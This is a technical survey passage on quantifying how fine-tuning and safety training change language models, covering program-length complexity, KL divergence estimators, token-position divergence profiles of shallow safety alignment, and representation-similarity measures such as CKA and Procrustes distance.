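The token-rank test looks at how often choices change, and the output-layer experiment at where in the network the change can be made. The program-length measure of Vergara-Browne and colleagues captures how much information the change needs. Formally, the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, is

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

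where P_θ is a program that can use the model, len(P) is the program's length in bits, and the score is its average performance on the task. Without access to the model, the complexity is written C(T_δ). The superficial alignment hypothesis then says that for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is high but C(T_δ | θ) is low: the task is hard to solve from scratch, but a short program is enough once the pretrained model is available.

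No procedure can compute the shortest program in general. But any program that reaches the required score gives an upper bound, since the shortest one can't be longer. The team built such programs in three ways:

- A prompt program stores instructions or examples and places them before each question.
- A data program stores training examples, fine-tunes the model on them, and then answers.
- An adapter program stores a small set of extra weights.

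The first two compress their text using the model's predictions, so text the model assigns high probability takes few bits. The length includes the Python script but excludes standard software libraries and all the computation used to find the program.

On GSM8K, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, and the script probably made up well over half of that length. A program of 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) reached 78.4%. The output-layer method of Chen and colleagues needed long programs and still gave low accuracy, at least on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. A change confined to one layer can therefore take more information to specify than a change that affects the whole network through a prompt.

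Post-training made the necessary programs much shorter. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The post-trained version scored higher on both tasks and improved little with programs longer than about 10,000 bits, which is about 500 times shorter for GSM8K and 2,500 times shorter for IFEval.

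Part of the reduction may be specific to these benchmarks, because the post-training data included both of their training sets. If so, post-training would have stored in the weights some of the information that a program otherwise had to provide. The definition also sets no threshold for a short program or a high score, so this version of the hypothesis is hard to refute. The team had no way to estimate C(T_δ), so it couldn't measure how much of the information came from the model.

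### Do gains stop after a few examples?

If alignment only selects a style, performance should level off after a small number of examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following and multi-step questions. Performance P grew roughly as a power law in the number of examples D, P ∝ D^(1/b). If b were 5, each doubling of the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.15. This can hold only over a limited range, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

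The team then sorted the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. The choice of examples also mattered. Llama 3 8B reached 14.7% on GSM8K after training on LIMA's 1,000 general examples, and 46.5% after training on 1,000 mathematics examples. Yet when GPT-4o judged the two models' answers to the mathematics problems, it preferred those of the LIMA-trained model in 84.4% of comparisons. Judges can evidently prefer answers for their style even when the answers are wrong, and much of the original support for the hypothesis came from preference judgements.

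The growing accuracy shows that a few examples don't achieve everything fine-tuning can. The extra examples could be teaching new reasoning or making existing reasoning more reliable, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis never required performance to level off early, which is why their definition includes a target score. Their results for Olmo 3 32B fit both positions. A program of about half a kilobyte was enough to reach 72.2% on GSM8K, but gaining the next six percentage points took a program about 275 times as long.

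## How far apart are the output distributions?

A divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they are identical. Token ranks can't show this distance. Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, and at one position the base model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, while the tuned model gives them 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The tokens rank in the same order under both models, but the divergence is above zero.

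### Comparing one position

The most common choice is the KL divergence, which has two directions:

forward KL = KL(base || tuned) = Σ base(v) · ln( base(v) / tuned(v) )

reverse KL = KL(tuned || base) = Σ tuned(v) · ln( tuned(v) / base(v) )

The sums run over every token v in the vocabulary, and the natural logarithm gives a result in nats. In the example, forward KL is 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.50) + 0.09 · ln(0.09/0.49), or 0.529 − 0.153 = 0.376 nats. The third token adds nothing because its probability didn't change. Reverse KL is 0.50 · ln(0.50/0.90) + 0.49 · ln(0.49/0.09), or −0.294 + 0.830 = 0.536 nats.

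The results differ because each direction weights the logarithms by a different model's probabilities. Forward KL is large when the tuned model has almost stopped producing something the base model produced fairly often, while reverse KL is large when the tuned model often produces something the base model almost never did. If fine-tuning had instead cut the second token's probability from 0.09 to one in a million and given the difference to the first token, forward KL would be 0.94 nats and reverse KL only 0.09. If the second token's probability fell to exactly zero, forward KL would be infinite, but reverse KL would hardly change.

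This asymmetry matters because the usual penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback is a reverse KL, which can stay modest even when the tuned model loses much of the base model's variety. If the tuned model keeps only some of the base model's answers, in their original proportions, its reverse KL is −ln s, where s is the total probability the base model gave those answers. Dropping answers that made up 99% of the base model's output therefore gives a reverse KL of only 4.6 nats.

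Papers don't use the names "forward" and "reverse" consistently. Many call a direction forward when the target distribution comes first, but they differ on which model they treat as the target, so the same formula can have either name. The order of the models inside the brackets is a safer guide.

Two other measures treat the models symmetrically. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

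TV = ½ Σ | base(v) − tuned(v) |

It is 0.40 in the example. If each model samples a token, their choices must differ at least 40% of the time, even when the software coordinates the random draws to make them match as often as possible. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, m:

JS = ½ KL(base || m) + ½ KL(tuned || m)

Here m is (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) and the result is 0.105 nats. This is the average information one sampled token gives about which of the two models generated it, if both were equally likely beforehand.

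| Tuned model's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.376 | 0.536 | 0.40 | 0.105 |
| 0.99, one in a million, 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Total variation can't exceed 1, and Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats. These limits keep both measures finite but make them less useful for long answers. Two models that almost never write the same answer will score close to the maximum whether they differ at one decisive token or at every token.

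### From one token to a whole answer

KL has a property that suits language models: the divergence between whole answers is a sum over token positions. Let cₜ stand for the prompt together with the answer's tokens before position t. Taking logarithms turns the product of next-token probabilities into a sum, so for a whole answer y

ln( tuned(y) / base(y) ) = Σₜ ln( tuned(yₜ | cₜ) / base(yₜ | cₜ) )

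Now average both sides over answers sampled from the tuned model. The left side becomes the reverse KL between whole answers. On the right, averaging over the next token in a given context turns each term into the KL between two next-token distributions. This gives

KL(tuned || base) = Σₜ E[ KL( tuned(· | cₜ) || base(· | cₜ) ) ]

where E is the average over contexts written by the tuned model. The marker that ends an answer counts as a token, so answers may have different lengths. Forward KL follows the same rule with the models exchanged, and its contexts come from the base model.

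The KL can depend heavily on where the contexts come from. Suppose the three-token choice opens an answer. If the answer starts with the second of the three tokens, the rest of it adds 1 nat in either direction; otherwise, the models agree completely from then on. The tuned model starts with that token 49% of the time, so the reverse KL for the whole answer is 0.536 + 0.49 = 1.03 nats. The base model does so only 9% of the time, so the forward KL is 0.376 + 0.09 = 0.47 nats.

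Whole-answer KL also captures a difference in refusals that a count of matching tokens misses. In the earlier 100-token example, the tuned model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.98, the base model gives it 0.001, and the two models agree completely afterwards. If all other openings count as one alternative, the first position contributes 6.67 nats of reverse KL and the rest contribute nothing. This total reflects how rarely the two models give the same answer.

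Many studies report the mean KL per token, which makes long and short answers easier to compare. In the refusal example, the mean is only about 0.07 nats, the same as for a model whose predictions differ slightly at every position. The result also depends on how the mean is taken across answers. If a 10-token refusal and a 500-token explanation each accumulate 5 nats, their per-token means are 0.5 and 0.01, which average 0.26. Dividing the total of 10 nats by the total of 510 tokens gives 0.02.

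Researchers can also compare the two models on fixed texts written by people or by a third model. The comparison is then easy to repeat and can include contexts that neither model would often produce. But the chain rule no longer applies, because the contexts don't occur with the same frequencies as in either model's own answers. Summing the per-token values therefore doesn't give whole-answer KL in either direction, even if the tuned model comes first in the formula at each token.

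### Estimating KL from samples

A language model can write infinitely many answers, so researchers estimate whole-answer KL from samples. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, compare several ways to do this. The simplest is plain Monte Carlo: sample M answers from the tuned model, then average the log ratios,

(1/M) Σₘ ln( tuned(yₘ) / base(yₘ) )

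This estimator is unbiased, so its average over many repetitions approaches the true KL. A single estimate can be negative, although KL never is. In the three-token example, half of all samples are the first token, which gives an estimate of ln(0.50/0.90) = −0.59.

John Schulman, a reinforcement learning researcher, proposed a correction in 2020 that many software libraries now use. It adds a control variate, a quantity whose average is already known:

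(1/M) Σₘ [ ln( tuned(yₘ) / base(yₘ) ) + α · ( base(yₘ) / tuned(yₘ) − 1 ) ]

The ratio base/tuned averages 1 over the tuned model's samples, so the added term averages zero and leaves the expected result unchanged. The term tends to be high when the log ratio is low, so a well-chosen α reduces the random variation. Schulman set α to 1, which prevents any estimate from being negative.

The estimator that Amini and colleagues propose uses Rao-Blackwellisation, a standard statistical technique that replaces part of a random estimate with its exact average. It still samples answers, but at each position it computes the KL over the whole vocabulary instead of using only the token that was sampled:

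(1/M) Σₘ Σₜ KL( tuned(· | cₘₜ) || base(· | cₘₜ) )

Here cₘₜ is the context at position t of sample m. This estimator is also unbiased, by the chain rule. Every term is a KL divergence, so no estimate can be negative. The paper also proves that the variance is never higher than plain Monte Carlo's. The extra computation is small because both models already produce probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

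For an answer of one token, the three methods give these results:

| Sampled token | Chance of sampling it | Monte Carlo | Control variate, α = 1 | Rao-Blackwellised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | −0.59 | 0.21 | 0.536 |
| Second | 49% | 1.69 | 0.88 | 0.536 |
| Third | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.536 |
| Standard deviation | | 1.14 | 0.34 | 0 |

All three estimators average 0.536. The Rao-Blackwellised estimator does not vary here because there is only one context. In longer answers, the contexts vary from sample to sample, so this estimator removes only part of the randomness.

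Schulman's correction works well in this example, but it can do badly after refusal training. In the "Sorry" example, 98% of single-sample estimates are 5.9 nats. The other 2% are 45 nats, because the base model is about 50 times as likely as the tuned model to open with something other than "Sorry". The standard deviation is 5.5 nats, compared with 1.5 for plain Monte Carlo. A small sample will usually miss the rare large values, which makes its estimate too low.

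Amini and colleagues found a similar problem in a real model. They took a version of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, that other developers had fine-tuned on film reviews, and used DPO to make its reviews more positive. Their KL therefore compares the DPO-tuned model with that fine-tuned version, not with the pretrained GPT-2. For each of 512 prompts, they drew 4,000 continuations from the DPO-tuned model and divided them into smaller batches to see how much the KL estimates varied.

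| Estimator | Mean estimate | Standard deviation, 1 sample per prompt | Standard deviation, 10 samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Control variate, α fitted to the data | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Control variate, α = 1 | 6.28 | 2.54 | 0.79 |
| Rao-Blackwellised | 6.76 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Squaring the standard deviations for one sample gives variances of about 0.026 for Monte Carlo and 0.012 for the Rao-Blackwellised estimator, so using the latter reduces variance roughly as much as doubling the number of samples. With α = 1, the variance was about 6.5, or about 250 times that of plain Monte Carlo. These figures are for averages over all the prompts, so an estimate for a single prompt would be much noisier.

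The failure with α = 1 depended on the prompt. The estimates varied most after neutral or negative openings, where the tuned model occasionally wrote a negative review that was far more likely under the reference model. The estimator is unbiased in theory, and the team attributes the low mean of 6.28 to numerical instability in computing the ratio.

The choice of estimator also affected training. The team ran reinforcement learning five times with a Monte Carlo estimator of the KL penalty's gradient and five times with a Rao-Blackwellised one. Rewards and KL values varied much more between the Monte Carlo runs. They then trained 18 models with each estimator at different penalty strengths. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL, 76% came from the Rao-Blackwellised runs.

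### Where in the answer do the models differ?

Plotting the KL at each token position shows whether two models differ at a single decisive choice or by a small amount throughout the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known plot of this kind. It compares the pretrained and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests. The researchers gave both versions of each model the same compliant answers, written by a third model, and computed KL(aligned || base) at each position.

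For both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer. The team called this shallow safety alignment. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, also reports that the changes from safety training are concentrated in early positions.

The profile uses fixed answers that an aligned model would rarely write, so most of their later contexts contribute almost nothing to that model's whole-answer reverse KL. The low values later in the profile show that once a compliant answer is under way, the aligned model predicts the next tokens much as the base model does, but they don't show how the two models compare along a refusal.

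Another experiment in the paper covers refusals. The aligned Llama model began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues started the base model's answers with one of five short refusal phrases, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The base models could already continue a refusal, so much of the difference in behaviour came from how the answer began. This agrees with the earlier finding that shifted tokens are concentrated at the start of aligned models' answers.

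### Why changes gather at the start

Two papers explain this pattern through which tokens training can change. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that training on the later words of a refusal teaches the model little because the base model already predicts them. In SFT, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit is p − 1, where p is the model's probability for that token. If the base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.001, the derivative is −0.999, so training strongly raises the logit. If it gives a later word a probability of 0.99, the derivative is only −0.01.

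The paper proves a more general result for SFT and DPO. Suppose the base model gives every token of the training answers after some position a probability above 1 − ε. Then the gradient of the next-token distribution at these positions is smaller than C√(2ε), where C bounds how strongly the weights can affect the logits. If the training steps are small enough, the distributions at these positions stay close to the base model's for a fixed number of updates.

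Real models meet this condition only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to successive tokens of existing answers to 256 harmful instructions. For both refusals and compliant answers, the average probability rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off at around 0.5, where the derivative is still half its maximum size. The measurements are therefore evidence that learning is weaker at later positions, but not that it stops there.

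Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning by a different route. The analysis assumes that training minimises

λ · E[harm] + KL(tuned || base)

where harm is a score from 0 to 1 for the whole answer and λ sets its importance. Let Hₜ be the expected harm once the first t tokens are known. A position affects the gradient of expected harm only if the choice of token there changes Hₜ. If the first few tokens settle whether an answer will be harmful, later positions receive no gradient from the harm score.

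Young measures a position's influence by its harm information,

Iₜ = E[ Var( Hₜ | earlier tokens ) ]

Suppose half of all answers open with a refusal and have a harm score of 0, and the other half open with compliance and have a score of 1. Expected harm is 0.5 before the first token and either 0 or 1 after it, so the harm information Iₜ is 0.25 at the first position and 0 at every later one. Young proves that if every position has its own parameters, the KL divergence at position t is at most of order λ²Iₜ for small λ.

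A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so an update that makes "Sorry" more likely at the start can also shift probabilities hundreds of tokens later. Young shows that the later KL may then be above zero, even though the change there is unrelated to harm. A high KL late in an answer therefore doesn't by itself show that safety training has usefully changed the model's behaviour there. Young suggests also measuring how likely the model is to return to a refusal from different points in an answer, but the paper is purely theoretical and does not make that measurement.

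### Training that changes more of the answer

Both explanations depend on the training answers and the objective, so a different kind of safety training could produce a different profile. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models distilled from it to assess a request's safety in their written reasoning. The "base" model in their comparison is therefore a reasoning model before the added safety training, rather than a model that has only been pretrained.

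The training began with SFT on 100 examples in which the model assesses the request, explains any malicious intent, refuses and suggests something safe. Reinforcement learning followed, with another language model scoring four properties:

- whether the working contains an explicit safety assessment
- whether the working and the final answer are free of harmful content
- whether the working and the final answer are consistent
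- whether the final answer is useful

These rewards depend on text throughout the response, so an opening refusal isn't enough to earn all of them.

Sun and colleagues computed KL(aligned || base) at every position and averaged it over all responses long enough to reach that position. On safety prompts, the divergence was high throughout the response. This contrasts clearly with the Llama and Gemma profiles from 2024, but the two studies also differ in their models, texts and training. In addition, the averages at late positions include only the longer responses, so a curve can change because the set of responses has changed.

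Behavioural tests suggest that the persistent divergence at least partly reflects a real change in the model's reasoning. On a benchmark that scores whether a model identifies the risks of a request in its reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 24.6% to 77.9%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a single safety reward raised it only to 27.3%, although both methods produced safe final answers in almost 99% of cases. The new format probably accounts for some of the KL divergence too, since a model that has learned to write its reasoning in a set order will use different words throughout.

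A second study found that divergence peaked in the middle of the output. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to tell the model to assess the user's intent, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and then reply. They trained instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 8 billion parameters to make better decisions in this format. Under the same system prompt, the trained model diverged from the untrained one throughout the assessment and most strongly around the decision, then less as the reply continued.

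Their profile also compares both models with the original model run without the system prompt. Both diverged sharply from it at the first token and remained different throughout the response. The untrained model is a useful null comparison because its weights were identical to the original's, so training can't explain its divergence. As with the chat template in Nakamura's comparison, the effect of a prompt that only one model receives can be mistaken for an effect of training.

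### Close on some prompts, far apart on others

Even with identical formatting, a KL value applies only to the prompts used to measure it. When Sun and colleagues repeated their measurement on general prompts, the divergence between the same two models stayed very low. Someone would conclude that safety training had hardly changed the model if they tested only general prompts, but that it had changed the model's predictions throughout if they tested only safety prompts.

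The training was designed to produce this difference. It mixed safety requests with mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems, and removed the conflicting part whenever the safety and reasoning updates conflicted. The 7-billion-parameter model's average on five general benchmarks fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. This fits the low KL on general prompts, but results from one training method aren't enough to establish that KL predicts forgetting.

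An average over mixed prompts mostly reflects the proportion of each type. Suppose the whole-answer KL between two models is 0.5 nats on general prompts and 20 nats on safety prompts. If 1% of the test prompts concern safety, the average is about 0.7 nats, and if half of them do, it is 10.25. Reporting the two groups separately avoids this problem and lets readers see whether fine-tuning changed the model only where its developers intended.

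## How similar are the internal representations?

To find where inside the network two models differ, researchers run both on the same inputs and compare their activations layer by layer. Each input gives one vector per model at each layer, usually the activation at the last token or the average over all tokens. Stacking the vectors from one layer gives a matrix X for the base model and a matrix Y for the tuned model, each with n rows (one per input) and p columns (one per dimension). A similarity measure reduces the two matrices to one number, and each measure ignores different kinds of change.

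### Five measures and what they ignore

The simplest measure is the cosine similarity of paired activations, averaged over the inputs:

cos(xᵢ, yᵢ) = xᵢ · yᵢ / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖yᵢ‖)

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two activation vectors and ignores their lengths, so it falls if one model's activations rotate and the other's don't. That makes it meaningless for two networks trained separately, because their dimensions don't correspond. A tuned model inherits its dimensions from the base model, so the comparison makes sense here. But if all activations share a large common component, every cosine will be close to 1. The cosine between activations for different inputs gives a baseline. Even a cosine well above that baseline doesn't rule out changes in the sparse features that make up the activations.

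Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA, which compares the inputs with each other inside each model before it compares the models. The usual version, linear CKA, subtracts the average activation from every row of X and then takes the dot product of every pair of rows. This gives an n × n table of how the inputs relate to one another. The same steps give a table for Y, and CKA is the cosine between the two tables. An equivalent formula is

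CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where X and Y are already centred and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds one direction in each model's activation space so that the inputs' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations or their squares. Applying any invertible linear map to a model's activations leaves the score unchanged, even if the map stretches some directions a thousandfold. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure with this property can't distinguish representations that have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 prompts, CCA would give almost any two models a perfect score. SVCCA reduces this problem by first keeping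 only the principal components (the directions of greatest variation) that account for a fixed share of the variance.

Procrustes distance centres both matrices, scales each to a Frobenius norm of 1, and finds the rotation or reflection R that brings Y closest to X. The distance that remains is

d = min over R of ‖X − YR‖

which runs from 0 to √2. Some papers report its square.

For each input, nearest-neighbour overlap counts how many of the k other inputs with the closest activations are the same in both models. It depends only on the order of the distances, so a distortion that preserves this order leaves the overlap unchanged. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that such a distortion can still change CKA.

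| Measure | Changes to one model's activations that leave the score the same |
|---|---|
| Mean cosine | rescaling any vector by a positive number |
| Linear CKA | rotation or reflection, equal rescaling of all vectors, adding one vector to all |
| CCA | any invertible linear map, adding one vector to all |
| SVCCA | as for CKA, plus linear maps that don't alter which subspace it keeps |
| Procrustes distance | as for CKA |
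| Nearest-neighbour overlap | as for CKA, plus anything else that preserves the order of distances |

The last row assumes straight-line distances. If software finds the neighbours by cosine instead, adding one vector to all the activations can change them.

### Three points in the plane

Suppose a base model has two-dimensional activations and represents three prompts as (1, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −2). Rotating them by 90 degrees gives (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (2, −1). Each new vector is perpendicular to the old one, so the cosine similarity between them is 0. But the triangle the points form has the same shape and size, so CKA is still 1.

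Now suppose that fine-tuning adds the vector (3, 0) to every point, giving (4, 0), (3, 2) and (2, −2). The cosines between the old and new points are 1, 0.55 and 0.32. The average of the three points has moved from (0, 0) to (3, 0), and CKA's centring step subtracts this average, which restores the original points. CKA is therefore 1 again, and it would still be 1 if the added vector were (3,000, 0).

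Moving a single point has the opposite effect. If (1, 0) moves to (10, 0) and the other points stay put, the cosine between each point's old and new vectors is 1, because the moved vector still points the same way, but CKA drops to 0.30.

| Change | Mean cosine | CKA | CCA | Procrustes distance | Nearest neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 90 degrees | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
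| Add (3, 0) to every point | 0.62 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Move (1, 0) to (10, 0) | 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 1 of 3 |

CCA is 1 in every row because a linear map and a shift can turn any triangle into any other. This is a small example of the theorem by Kornblith and colleagues.

A shift in average activations matters most for alignment, because Nakamura found one across harmful and harmless requests. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that CKA removes such a shift by construction. Procrustes distance removes it too. A simple remedy is to report the distance between the two models' average activations alongside CKA.

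### Where in the network do the models differ?

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the internal representations of pretrained models with those of their SFT versions. They chose Mistral-7B and four sizes of OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, because they could find versions of these models trained with SFT but not preference tuning. For each layer, they averaged the activations over the tokens of each input, using 1,000 inputs from each of seven datasets that included mathematics, programming and encyclopaedia text.

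In the 32-billion-parameter model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. The distance between the two models' average activations was below 1 for most of the network and rose above 12 in the last five layers. Part of that rise may be due to scale, since activations also grow much larger near the output. However, cosine similarity, which does not depend on vector length, fell there too. The paper describes a similar late drop at the other model sizes.

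Properties measured on each model separately hardly differed. The effective rank of the activations, roughly the number of directions they use, followed nearly the same curve across layers before and after SFT. This fits a version of the superficial alignment hypothesis in which most of the network keeps its representations and the last layers adapt them to a new kind of answer. But the layers that change most may not be the ones that cause the new behaviour.

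Zhao and colleagues suggest that the late change occurs because the loss applies at the output and the training signal weakens as backpropagation carries it towards the earlier layers. When they fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model on a separate task, the attention weights changed about twice as much in the final layer as in the early ones. If this explanation is right, the depth profile might reflect where the optimiser made its largest updates more than where the model stores conversational behaviour.

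### Do larger updates explain the pattern?

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, tested this explanation with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models of 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each run, Billa compared activations before and after training on 290 fixed inputs at seven depths, then fitted a straight line to the amount of change against depth. A positive slope means the representations changed more in layers closer to the output. Under ordinary training, the slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs, with both Procrustes distance and CKA.

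The control removes the difference in update size. After every training step, it rescales each layer's update so that

‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ = 0.001

where W is the layer's weights and ΔW is their change in that step. The update keeps its direction, but every layer now moves by the same proportion. If larger updates near the output caused the whole pattern, the slope should disappear.

It disappeared in some models but not in others. The table gives the Procrustes slopes for next-token prediction, the training objective closest to SFT. In sequential blocks, the feed-forward network processes the output of attention. In parallel blocks, both read the same input and the model adds their outputs.

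| Model | Block type | Slope, ordinary training | Slope, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |

The contrast between block types didn't hold in larger models. With equal steps, the slope was 0.099 in OPT-1.3B and 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B. The slope also depended on the training objective. When models were trained to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same text, the slope with equal steps was negative in both parallel models and, for one of the two methods tested, in OPT-125m.

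Update size therefore explains part of the pattern, though how much it explains depends on the model and the objective. Billa interprets any remaining slope as a sign of structure in the representations, but a simpler cause could also contribute. Each layer receives activations that earlier layers have already altered, so changes can accumulate with depth even if every layer's weights move equally.

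The models also differed in how the change was spread across layers. The final layer accounted for 98% of the total change measured by CKA in GPT-2 but 47% in Pythia. Some of this difference may come from the measure itself, because a few large directions can dominate CKA and hide changes in the others.

These results don't establish what happened in the OLMo 2 models. Billa's runs all used Wikipedia text and included no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the equal-step runs stopped at 1.4 billion parameters. Repeating SFT on OLMo 2 with equal steps would be a direct test. Until then, a drop in CKA in the last layers is weak evidence that alignment is located there, because almost any fine-tuning produces such a drop.

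### How CKA can mislead

The moved point in the small example illustrates a general weakness of CKA. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) prove that moving some of the points, or even one, far enough can greatly reduce CKA. In one experiment, they generated two clusters of 10,000 random points and moved one cluster away from the other. CKA fell below 0.2, even though the clusters remained separate and nothing changed inside either one.

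They found the same in an image classifier. Moving the representations of one class of images in a direction that kept the classes apart reduced CKA to nearly zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. They also trained networks to produce chosen patterns of CKA scores, including one shaped like a Christmas tree. Accuracy on the image task stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%, compared with 85.9% originally.

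Safety training could easily shift the activations for only some prompts. If it shifts those for harmful requests but not harmless ones, CKA will fall by an amount that depends on the mix of prompts. CKA will stay at 1 if the shift is the same for every prompt tested, so a researcher who tested only harmful requests might get 1.

CKA can also miss a loss of information. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. To measure the information that remained, they trained a simple classifier on the activations to recognise the sentiment of film reviews, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

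| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

CKA reacts late because it squares the sizes of the directions, so the largest ones dominate. Projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to important directions, looks best here but fails a different test. It rated layer 7 of one BERT model as more similar to every other layer of the same model than to layer 7 of a model with a different seed. Procrustes distance was the most consistent across the paper's tests. None of the three measures predicted how well models would handle a set of unusual questions about numbers; their rank correlations with performance were 0.12 or less.

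Small changes are also hard to see in CKA because they lower the score disproportionately little. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives a bound on 1 − CKA that grows with the square of the change in activations, so a change one-tenth as large lowers the score by about a hundredth as much. When one direction accounts for nearly all the variation, the leading term of the bound implies that a CKA of 0.98 requires a change at least a tenth as large as the centred activations. OLMo 2's activations may therefore have changed more than the plateau above 0.98 suggests.

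The bottom of the scale is uncertain too, since unrelated activations score above zero. For independent random noise with p dimensions and n inputs, the expected CKA is roughly p/(n + p), or 0.83 with 5,000 dimensions and 1,000 inputs. Real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions, which lowers this baseline, but a score of 0.94 is hard to judge without knowing the baseline. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a debiased version that removes most of the effect. Some error remains because CKA is a ratio of estimated quantities, and *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) notes that CKA has no unbiased estimator. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that noise can also lower the score, as when irrelevant noise is added to one of two identical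 representations.

No other measure is clearly better than CKA in general. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 measures on models whose similarity they could establish independently, for example by training some on correct labels and others on random ones. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Even for language models, CKA had limited success. Among BERT models that differed only in their random seed, the rank correlation between similarity scores and differences in output probabilities was 0.48 for CKA, 0.54 for nearest-neighbour overlap and 0.40 for Procrustes distance. For differences in accuracy, the correlations were −0.06, 0.17 and −0.14, none statistically significant. The benchmark covers only the last layer of classifiers, so it doesn't show which measure works best for comparing a base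 model with an assistant.

### Measuring how representations turn between layers

*MENTIS* (Saha, Raina and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing CKA with a measure of how a model's activations change direction from one layer to the next. The paper compares an instruction-tuned model with the same model after preference tuning, so it leaves out the change from the pretrained model.

MENTIS first reduces the activations to 64 dimensions. For one prompt with T tokens, let C₁ and C₂ be the activations at two neighbouring layers, each with its average over the tokens subtracted. The main measure, called torsion, is

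M = C₁ᵀC₂ / T

torsion = ‖ (M − Mᵀ) / 2 ‖

The matrix M records how each dimension at one layer varies with each dimension at the next. Subtracting its transpose removes the symmetric part and leaves the part associated with rotation. The team computes torsion separately for each model and takes the difference. A related version tracks the direction in which moving an activation would make the expected answer's first token more likely, and adds up the angles by which that direction turns from layer to layer.

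Preference tuning changed torsion by 0.002 to 0.008. These changes are small next to the models' torsion of 0.97 to 0.99, but well above numerical noise, since comparing a model with itself gave differences below 0.0001. Torsion varied more than CKA between concepts such as justice and war, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.64 compared with 0.08. It also separated safe from unsafe prompts better, scoring 0.89 compared with 0.61 for CKA and 0.5 for chance. Safe prompts showed the larger change in all four pairs of models.

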